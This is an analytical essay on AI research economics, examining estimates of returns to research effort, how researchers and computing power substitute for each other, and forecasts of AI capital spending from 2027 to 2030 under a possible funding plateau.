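Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures of research effort for language models. When they counted papers on language processing, their central estimate of r was above 1, and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. They also looked at a single lab, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew at a rate of 1.3 and its staff at a rate of 0.85, or factors of about 3.7 and 2.3 a year. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, and taking 1.1 as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, they could calculate r directly:

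r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

The weights are a guess at how research spending divides between computing power and people, but they have little effect on r here. Ho and Whitfill thought computing power's share could be anywhere from 59% to 75%, and over that range r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93.

They also warn that Jones wrote the equation for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It may fail badly if AI systems multiply the number of researchers by orders of magnitude in a few years. This is less of a problem under a funding plateau, since research effort would stay close to levels labs have already reached.

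Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach and explain why shares of spending can serve as weights. A lab that wants the most progress for its money will move funds between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. At that point, if an input takes two-thirds of the budget, 1% more of it raises research effort by 0.67%. If the lab misjudges what its researchers need, the shares reflect only what it believes works.

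They then assume that staff and experiment compute both triple each year, so research effort also triples, however the two are weighted. Algorithmic efficiency triples too, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. This is close to the 0.95 for OpenAI, but the two results are far from independent, because both rely on the assumption that efficiency triples each year and both measure effort at much the same labs and over a similar period.

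Both calculations also leave out AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues defend this by arguing that the estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, when AI contributed little. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a higher range for r, about 1 to 4. It defines r as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. While effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so this definition gives the same answer as dividing software's growth rate by effort's. If λ is below 1, the two methods give different answers once effort stops growing.

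Eth and Davidson gave most weight to the value of 1.4 for computer vision. They also made a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data, while programming jobs and computer-science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They then raised their range for two reasons. Techniques applied after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, might increase r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture, might plausibly double it again.

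These adjustments are judgements, and they explain much of the gap between 1.4 and the top of the range. Forethought's range also covers more than savings in training compute, since it includes software that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 when the amount of hardware stays constant, reasoning that growing computing power probably produced some of the past gains. A plateau would be closer to that case than to the boom years.

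### How easily the number moves

The estimate of r is a ratio of two uncertain growth rates, and reasonable changes to either can double it. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r is 1.0. If effort grew only 1.6-fold a year, which we might get by counting only a lab's researchers and assuming that most new hires do other jobs, r is ln 3 divided by ln 1.6, or 2.3. If effort tripled but efficiency grew tenfold, r is 2.1.

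| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort grows 1.6-fold | r if effort grows 2.6-fold | r if effort grows threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Some combinations are more plausible than others. An effort growth factor of 1.6 leaves out experiment compute, which makes up most research spending and has grown much faster. But the available data don't rule out an r of 2.

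### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The numerator is probably less certain than the denominator. The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho, which covers only the first stage of training. After a data update, the 95% confidence interval for that factor is 1.5 to 64 a year, according to Epoch AI. If research effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.8 based on that interval alone.

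Researchers estimate the speed of algorithmic progress in two ways. One is to choose a level of capability and track how much training compute models need to reach it over time. Few models are at any given level, and comparing just two can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would increase more than 200 million times in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model that links capability, compute and release date. The 2024 study did this and assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

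Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho now puts progress across all stages of training at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Studies from 2025 support a figure above 3. One that Ho worked on found a factor of 6, and another, by Aaron Scher, had a median of 16. The 2024 estimate also left out the gains from training models to reason. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models matched older models trained with about ten times as much compute.

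Some evidence points to slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. They also take annual factors of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for frontier models from the 2025 work on transformers and scale. These figures all cover only the first stage of training. For all stages, they list an estimate of 3.5 a year.

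Measured gains can also be larger than those available to the most advanced models. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Counts of training compute usually leave out what was used to train the larger model, so the small one looks like a large advance in efficiency. But distillation doesn't help a lab build a model more capable than any it already has.

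Ho's factor of 10 should not be compared with an older figure for research effort, because Ho thinks that progress may have sped up in recent years, and AI systems began to do much more of the research over the same period. If efficiency now grows tenfold a year and research effort, including the work of AI systems, grows fivefold (an invented figure), r is 1.4 rather than the 2.1 implied by a tripling of effort. The factor of 3 for efficiency and the tripling of effort are at least closer in time, which is a good reason to use r = 1 as the starting point for the labs' own research.

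### Which research counts, and when

The choice of input can matter as much as the speed of progress. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because they could not decide which research had caused it. Work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Language models have similarly mixed origins. The transformer uses residual connections, which came largely from research on computer vision, so a count of papers on language would miss that research.

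A narrow measure of research effort usually grows faster than a broad one in a young field, because it starts from a smaller base. Total staff at Anthropic have recently grown 2.7-fold a year, while machine learning papers used to grow 1.4-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, dividing its logarithmic growth rate by that of staff gives an r of 1.1, and dividing it by that of papers gives 3.3. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) instead combines computing power with the number of people who work in occupations relevant to AI research.

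Ho and Whitfill think that spillovers from universities probably make the true r higher than estimates from lab data, because universities' staff and computing power have grown more slowly than the labs'. If outside research produced part of the labs' progress, freezing lab budgets would stop only some of the growth in research effort, unless university funding also stopped growing.

The calculations of r for language models also don't treat spending on training data as a separate input. Ho argues that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on it. If this spending has grown faster than staff and computing power, research effort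 has grown faster than the calculations assume, and r is lower than they suggest.

Spending growth can overstate the growth of research effort in a large field, even after adjusting for higher pay. Erdil and colleagues point out that a company's next hire may be less productive than its average researcher.

Delays cause a different kind of error. New staff take time to become useful, and a method they discover this year may not appear in a released model until next year. A constant delay causes no error while effort grows steadily, because last year's growth rate is the same as this year's. The error appears when the growth rate changes, as it did when OpenAI began hiring much faster after releasing ChatGPT.

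Even without such delays, progress adjusts slowly to a change in the growth rate of effort. Suppose that research effort has long grown 1.6-fold a year and then starts to triple each year. With the exponents from Stockfish, the growth rate of efficiency would climb from 0.39 towards 0.90, reaching about 0.58 after two years. Dividing 0.58 by the new growth rate of effort, 1.10, would give an r of 0.53, although the true value is 0.82. Estimates that rely on the hiring boom of 2023–2025 could therefore be too low.

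### Two rising trends

These problems would matter little if researchers could observe what happens when effort rises and falls. But in most fields, effort and efficiency have both risen smoothly for decades, and two such trends will produce a precise-looking estimate of r even if neither caused the other.

Such trends can prove little. In data on the American economy, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of these data are worth about as much as three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers caused the growth must have other reasons.

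Stockfish passes the same statistical test, because the number of tests its developers ran each day did not track efficiency so closely. If running more tests had no effect on efficiency, the chance of seeing such a strong link between the two would be about 0.4%. But developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress would be driving effort. To rule this out, Erdil and colleagues needed something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, and they found nothing suitable.

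Researchers cannot run the test for language models because they have only an average rate of progress. Dividing ln 3 by ln 3 gives 1 whether or not the extra researchers and experiments caused the gains. Larger training runs could have caused some of those gains, as the 2025 work on transformers suggests. Ho argues in the Epoch AI article that existing estimates overstate r for this reason, though he calls the evidence shaky.

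Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the link with scale. Labs may have found methods that work best in large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If training compute had been fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that save compute at their current scale. On this view, a plateau would shift research toward such methods, and estimates based on past data would overstate the slowdown.

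A real plateau might not show how much algorithmic progress more research effort buys, since hiring, experiments and training runs could all stop growing together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover.

Even an exact value of r would not determine how quickly progress slows. The value of r is 1 whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.4, but once effort stops growing, progress slows much faster in the first case because each gain makes the next one harder by a larger margin. Among these fields, only Stockfish has data good enough to estimate λ and β separately with reasonable precision, so AI forecasters have to use the chess estimates or assume values.

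## Is AI research held back by people or by computing power?

A lab might keep hiring after it can no longer add chips, or keep adding chips after it runs out of good people to hire. If there is too little computing power for experiments, researchers who join after chip growth ends will spend much of their time waiting for machines, and algorithmic progress will slow even as the team grows. If there are too few skilled people, the existing chips can support more work, and progress depends mainly on how long hiring continues.

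Labs could well hire more staff without getting new chips. Large data centres take longer to build than small ones, and Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects this to slow the growth of computing power. Labs may then find it harder to get the compute they need for experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can readily make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. Researchers and computing power could be either. A team that is short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, but it still needs computing power to test its ideas.

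The usual way to express this is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For research effort (R), experiment compute (E) and human researchers (L), leaving AI systems aside, it reads:

R = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Both inputs are measured relative to today, so E and L start at 1. At that starting point, a 1% rise in experiment compute raises research effort by w%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. People and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, R = E^w × L^(1−w).

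Suppose a lab freezes its experiment compute and hires until it has ten times as many researchers, with w at 0.5. If substitution is easy, with σ at 2, then ρ is 0.5:

R = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

If substitution is hard, with σ at 0.5, then ρ is −1:

R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

With hard substitution, no amount of hiring could push research effort above 2, because the 0.5 that stands for the frozen compute never shrinks.

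| Researchers multiplied by | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Any number, however large | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 2 |

Doubling the staff gives nearly the same result in every column. A lab whose staff grows 2.5-fold a year takes two and a half years to grow tenfold, so for the first year after chip growth ended, the result would depend a great deal on the weight w and hardly at all on σ.

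Ho and Whitfill calculated r for OpenAI using a computing share, w, of 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for labour. The low end of their range for w, 0.59, comes from a 2024 budget of $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. The high end, 0.75, comes from counting only research staff, adding their equity to their salaries and including a broader set of research spending.

If σ is 1 with these weights, and labs keep expanding their staff 2.5-fold a year while experiment compute stays fixed, research effort grows at a rate of 0.33 × 0.92 = 0.30, or about 1.35-fold a year. If hiring stops instead and experiment compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, effort grows 2.2-fold. For the same reason, Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of r to a third when only labour can grow, which puts all of their central estimates below 1.

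If σ is below 1, even the factor of 1.35 is too high after the first year or two. In the example with σ at 0.5, adding 1% more staff raises research effort by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% once the team has grown tenfold.

### An estimate with two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ at frontier labs. They used the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do, the CES formula implies a straight line:

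ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing power)

The slope of the line is σ, so estimating σ meant measuring how much labs had increased computing power per employee as the relative price of computing power fell.

They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from company accounts where available, mostly DeepMind's, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced computing power at what cloud companies charged to rent the chips each lab was probably using. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, so they assumed that ratio for every lab in every year.

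In the first version of the analysis, σ was 2.58, which makes people and computing power strong substitutes. At that value, and again with equal weights, a lab that froze its compute and hired ten times as many researchers would raise its research effort 4.6-fold.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They did this because experiments may have to grow with the largest models to remain informative. They multiplied the number by a constant to allow for small experiments that predict the results of big ones. When they added training compute to the equation for estimating σ, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers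 doesn't increase research output unless the number of experiments also grows.

Both answers interpret the fact that wages have become a smaller share of what labs spend on research. They differ in how they measure the price of computing power. The price per operation fell, and by that measure labs are spending a larger share of their budgets on computing power because it is cheaper, substituting it for researchers. But a frontier-scale experiment came to cost more, since training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. By that measure, labs are spending a larger share on computing power even as its price rises, presumably because they can't do without it.

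The two versions still gave very different estimates in most of the checks. With DeepMind's data alone, the estimates were 2.30 and about zero, and without 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research, they were 2.64 and −0.13. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all the checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make people and computing power mild complements rather than substitutes.

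Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. If the first were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second depends more heavily on the weakest data. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes, so the analysis fixes by assumption one of the two inputs it is meant to compare. Whitfill and Wu say the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed. Causes may also run in both directions, since cheaper computing power could make good researchers more valuable and raise their wages. Four companies, most of which were scaling up at the same time, also provide little independent evidence.

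The assumed ratio of experiment computing to training computing now looks doubtful. If 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, as Epoch AI later estimated, experiments used nine times as much as final training runs. An error in the ratio would distort the estimate of σ only if the factor it was off by changed from year to year, and nobody outside the labs has the yearly figures. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

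### Must experiments grow with the models?

The effect of a plateau on research depends on which of the two versions is right. The end of chip growth removes most of the growth in research effort if raw computing power matters, but a freeze might remove none of it if frontier-scale experiments matter instead.

A lab that uses 90 units of computing power for experiments and 10 for its final training run can run nine experiments as large as the final run. If its computing power stops growing and it keeps the same split, it can still run nine next year. If it doubles the final run to stay ahead of competitors, it has 80 units left for experiments that now need 20 each, so it can run only four. On this view, labs can run fewer full-size experiments because they keep making their models larger, and the decline would stop if a plateau also stopped training runs from growing.

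Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that the number of frontier-scale experiments cannot be a hard limit on AI progress. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-scale experiments the whole field could run fell significantly. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but there is no clear sign that it did. The decline is weaker evidence about a single lab, whose chip supply may have grown as fast as its training runs. But even with a constant number of experiments, a decade of steady progress is hard to explain if ideas were becoming harder to find and extra researchers added nothing.

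Davidson also describes several ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips. Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, stop failing ones early, or work on improvements that need little computing power, such as the software that lets a model use tools. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. In a plateau, the number of experiments could therefore keep growing after E had stopped growing, though at a falling rate.

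Part of Davidson's argument is about the CES formula itself. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American factories by Oberfield and Raval (2014), which found a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital. Davidson calculates that this value would cap AI software progress at about six times its current speed, no matter how many researchers a lab had or how clever they were. Published estimates for other parts of the economy imply caps between about 2 and 100. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, the cap is 32.

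That figure of roughly thirtyfold is a judgement about what unlimited talent could do, based on reflection and conversations with AI researchers, and then converted into a value of ρ. The criticism of the factory data is stronger. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, and the columns of the table above are almost identical over that range. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when one input grows a hundredfold. They also cover a short period, and companies find ways to use a new mix of inputs given longer to adapt.

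The cap also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1). If λ were 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort would raise the pace less than sixfold. Labs that keep hiring people during a plateau would still be far from the cap. Ten times the staff would raise effort 2.8-fold with a σ of 0.83, compared with 3.2-fold if there were no cap.

Researchers at the labs seem to feel the shortage of computing power more than these calculations suggest. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power grew as usual. This would multiply research labour by 900. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle. One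 said experiments were already queued for chips. The interviewees' guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

With equal weights and a λ of 1, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, and a speed-up of 20 to about 0.93. All of these values make people and computing power complements, but the lowest implies a hard limit just above today's pace, while the highest implies a limit that no human workforce would ever reach. The sample was tiny, and Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts. By contrast, in an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), more respondents named talent than computing power as important to the success of their projects.

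### How small can a useful experiment be?

Henry Josephson, whose team had sorted known improvements by how much they depend on computing power, replied to Davidson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), written for Epoch AI. He accepts that labs don't need constant frontier-scale runs, but thinks Davidson overlooks how much larger "small" experiments have become. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of top-end chips is small compared with training GPT-4, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. If the smallest useful experiment keeps growing, a lab with a fixed stock of chips will be able to run fewer and fewer experiments.

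One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. Its inventors tested it on small models in 2019, when memory was rarely a problem, and its value became obvious only as models grew. Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 or GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team limited to the smaller models could have tried the method and rejected it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target in its experiments rose.

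Researchers may be able to find an improvement in small experiments even if its benefit grows with scale. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took roughly 10^19 operations to train, millions of times fewer than a frontier training run uses now, yet the design was already clearly better than its rivals. If an advantage grows smoothly with scale, a few small experiments can reveal the trend. Multi-query attention is a poor example of a gain that researchers can find only at scale, because anyone can calculate on paper how much memory it will save in a larger model. Josephson's team also tested it by measuring how well a small model predicted text, which multi-query attention is not meant to improve.

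Josephson's argument is stronger for abilities that small models lack, because researchers can't predict when an ability will appear from a series of zero scores. Much recent progress has come from training models to reason and use tools, and small models may be too weak to test new methods for doing this. How many future improvements come from such methods probably matters more than the transformer's record.

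DeepSeek's V3 model is evidence for both positions. Export controls had limited the company's access to the best chips, and its final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours, on more powerful chips. A shortage of computing power didn't prevent large gains in efficiency. But according to Josephson, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and a company that trains a model with 671 billion parameters is short of chips only compared with its richest competitors.

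In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues still described the evidence on this point as mixed (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). They write that experiments that use little computing power may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and could get better at it.

### The slow corporations

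A thought experiment from 2025, meant to work around the missing data, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Like the median employee of a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab that has hired fast | Like the 100 best in the world |
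| Top-end chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years in total | About 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier lab of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same lab after AI systems that think 50 times as fast as human researchers have taken over the research. Most people would expect SlowCorp, which has much less labour, to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. Proponents guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. If losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, they argue, then gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much, and their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why extra labour would stop being useful at exactly the level that labs employ today. Slower-thinking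 beings with the same chips could have claimed that extra labour would not help them either, and they would have been wrong.

Critics objected that SlowCorp is helpless for reasons other than a lack of labour. It has 625,000 chips for every employee and no time to finish a normal training run. They argued that a company that had always had few people and many chips would have automated its search for good experiments and learned to train models in a day. The proponents partly anticipated this objection and suggested imagining that each of SlowCorp's chips is 50 times as fast. Others doubted that so many researchers could work together without waste, since a thousand research groups might arrive at the same 20 insights 50 times over.

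A deeper problem is that the harm from losing researchers doesn't show how much a lab would benefit from gaining them. In the CES formula, a tenfold cut and a tenfold increase change research effort by the same factor only when σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, with equal weights, losing nine-tenths of its researchers cuts a lab's research effort to less than a fifth, but having ten times as many doesn't double it. If σ is 2, the same loss cuts effort by a factor of only 2.3, while a tenfold increase in staff raises it 4.3-fold. So a strong feeling that SlowCorp would be crippled is, if anything, a reason to think that people and computing power are complements, and that extra labour would disappoint. The same problem applies when Chan and colleagues appeal to symmetry by noting that progress would slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower.

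Today's staffing level need not be a coincidence either. If people and chips are complements, labs that balance their spending on the two will settle at exactly the point where a shortage of either begins to hold back the other. The proponents can reply that computing power for AI experiments has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, far more than the number of researchers, without either becoming useless. That is evidence against a low σ for raw computing power, but σ could still be low for frontier-scale experiments, whose number has not grown nearly as much.

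### Experiments on research itself

Existing data can't distinguish between these possibilities, so Ho and Whitfill want researchers to generate better data. They propose giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and also taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in steadily larger ones. If most of the gains persist at larger scales, a plateau in chips would harm research less. But a test at the frontier costs as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could complete the series. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a modelling paper from October 2026, leaves experiment compute to future research.

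Cunningham and colleagues go further and propose that labs assign both staff and computing power at random. This would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper alternatives. A lab could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

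The survey would measure the weights well but σ poorly. With equal weights, doubling only the number of researchers raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and no manager's guess is accurate enough to tell these apart. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would separate the two cases much better, because research effort would rise to 4.3 times its original level if σ is 2 and 1.8 times if it is 0.5. However, few managers have seen a team grow that much without getting more chips.

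## If AI funding stopped growing, would research budgets stop growing too?

Frontier labs pay for chips and researchers from the same funds, but a funding plateau might not stop both from growing. Much depends on why the money levels off. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- *Investors withdraw.* Lenders and shareholders lose confidence in AI and stop providing more money each year.
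- *Chips or power run short.* Labs still have money, but nobody can build data centres fast enough for them to spend it on.
- *Revenue stops growing.* Customers already buy about as much AI as they want, and companies set their budgets in line with sales.

The argument that chip spending and hiring slow together applies best when investors withdraw. If chips run short, a lab could in principle spend the money on researchers instead, and if revenue stops growing, its managers choose where to save. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites the market analyst Ed Yardeni, who similarly lists financial, physical and political constraints on the boom. Political opposition to data centres has much the same effect as a power shortage, because both leave companies with money they can't spend on computing power.

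### Capital expenditure from 2027 to 2030

Most forecasts cover the *hyperscalers*, the technology companies that run the largest data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and, in some counts, Oracle. Their spending is a rough guide to how much computing power labs will be able to rent. Analysts expect it to reach about $800 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The worldwide total in the title also includes other companies and countries.

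Forecasters agree that spending will rise in 2027, and most expect much slower growth in 2028. In July, the bank UBS expected hyperscalers' capital expenditure to grow by 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028 (Masoni, 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, Reuters). Later forecasts for 2027 are higher. In a Chinese report from late November (文, 2026, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*), JPMorgan expects AI-related capital expenditure to almost double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, but expects quarterly growth to slow to nearly zero by early 2028. In the same report, Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to spend 50% more in 2027, and Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow by 12% in 2028.

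The research firm Capital Economics is the most pessimistic of these forecasters. It expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall in 2028, according to Ma's *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (2026). The fall would be about 10%, according to 新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026).

Few published forecasts reach 2030, and those that do differ widely. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, which uses projections from March 2026, shows AI capital expenditure rising every year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a consensus forecast in which spending barely changes after 2027, while Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* cites one in which spending doubles between 2026 and 2030.

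| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July 2026 | Hyperscalers | Up 25% | Up 6% | |
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | All AI-related | Almost doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Nearly flat from early in the year | |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | | Up 12% | |
| Goldman Sachs, latest | Hyperscalers | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | | |
| Goldman Sachs, March projections | All AI-related | Up 32%, to $1.0 trillion | Up 21%, to $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion, then $1.6 trillion |
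| Capital Economics, November 2026 | AI investment | Slower growth | Down about 10% | |
| Consensus cited by Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion, then $1.2 trillion |
| Consensus cited by Apollo | Hyperscalers | Much slower growth | | About $2 trillion by 2030 |

JPMorgan's figures come closest to a plateau. The bank expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on new data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027.

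Forecasters have tended to predict a slowdown in this boom too early. In August, JPMorgan raised its growth forecast for the main American cloud companies from 63% to 80% for 2026 and from 40% to 50% for 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通：AI资本开支或达5.5万亿美元，联想服务器业务盈利拐点确认* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 2.8% of American GDP in 2028 and says earlier technology booms peaked at 2% to 5%. By that comparison, spending could keep growing for several more years or already be close to its peak.

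Spending would still rise if its growth slowed, and even a fall would not immediately shrink the stock of chips. Suppose that companies bought 80% more chips each year until 2026 and then held their purchases constant, while 30% of the stock wore out each year, the rate that *GATE* uses. The stock would still grow by 31% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. If purchases fell by 10% in 2027, the stock would still grow by 25% that year. Capital Economics' forecast also leaves spending in 2028 above its 2026 level, as long as spending grows by more than about 11% in 2027.

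### If investors withdraw

Hyperscalers paid for the start of the boom out of their own profits, but they now borrow heavily. Masoni cites figures from Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, showing that investors' bids for technology companies' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on sale in February 2026 to less than twice the amount on sale by July. In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that disappointing returns could cause a sudden pullback in financing.

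*AI崩盘终极推演*, by 董, describes a scenario by Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard in which the boom ends in early 2028. The technology giants survive, but many smaller cloud companies and independent model developers default on their debts. Perkins also warns that about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, mostly loss-making AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If so, sales would not protect the labs from a loss of investor confidence, because many of their customers would run out of money at the same time.

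Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a sense of how well a leading lab could withstand a halt in funding growth. Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, but it also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that holders can exchange for shares.

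Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover its operating expenses for eight quarters at the current rate. A lab in that position could keep hiring for some time after investors lost interest.

Anthropic's future obligations are far larger, at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth. If it couldn't cancel or resell this capacity, it would have to keep paying for chips after investors withdrew and look for savings elsewhere, including in salaries. Hiring could then stop before computing power stopped growing, the opposite of what a lab would want if it hoped to make up for a lack of chips with more researchers.

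Share-based pay, about two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter, would make matters worse. If the shares lost half their value, the company would have to hand out twice as many, or pay about $550 million more in cash each quarter, to keep staff pay the same. But it might not need to, because rivals' shares would probably have fallen too and fewer companies would be bidding for the same people.

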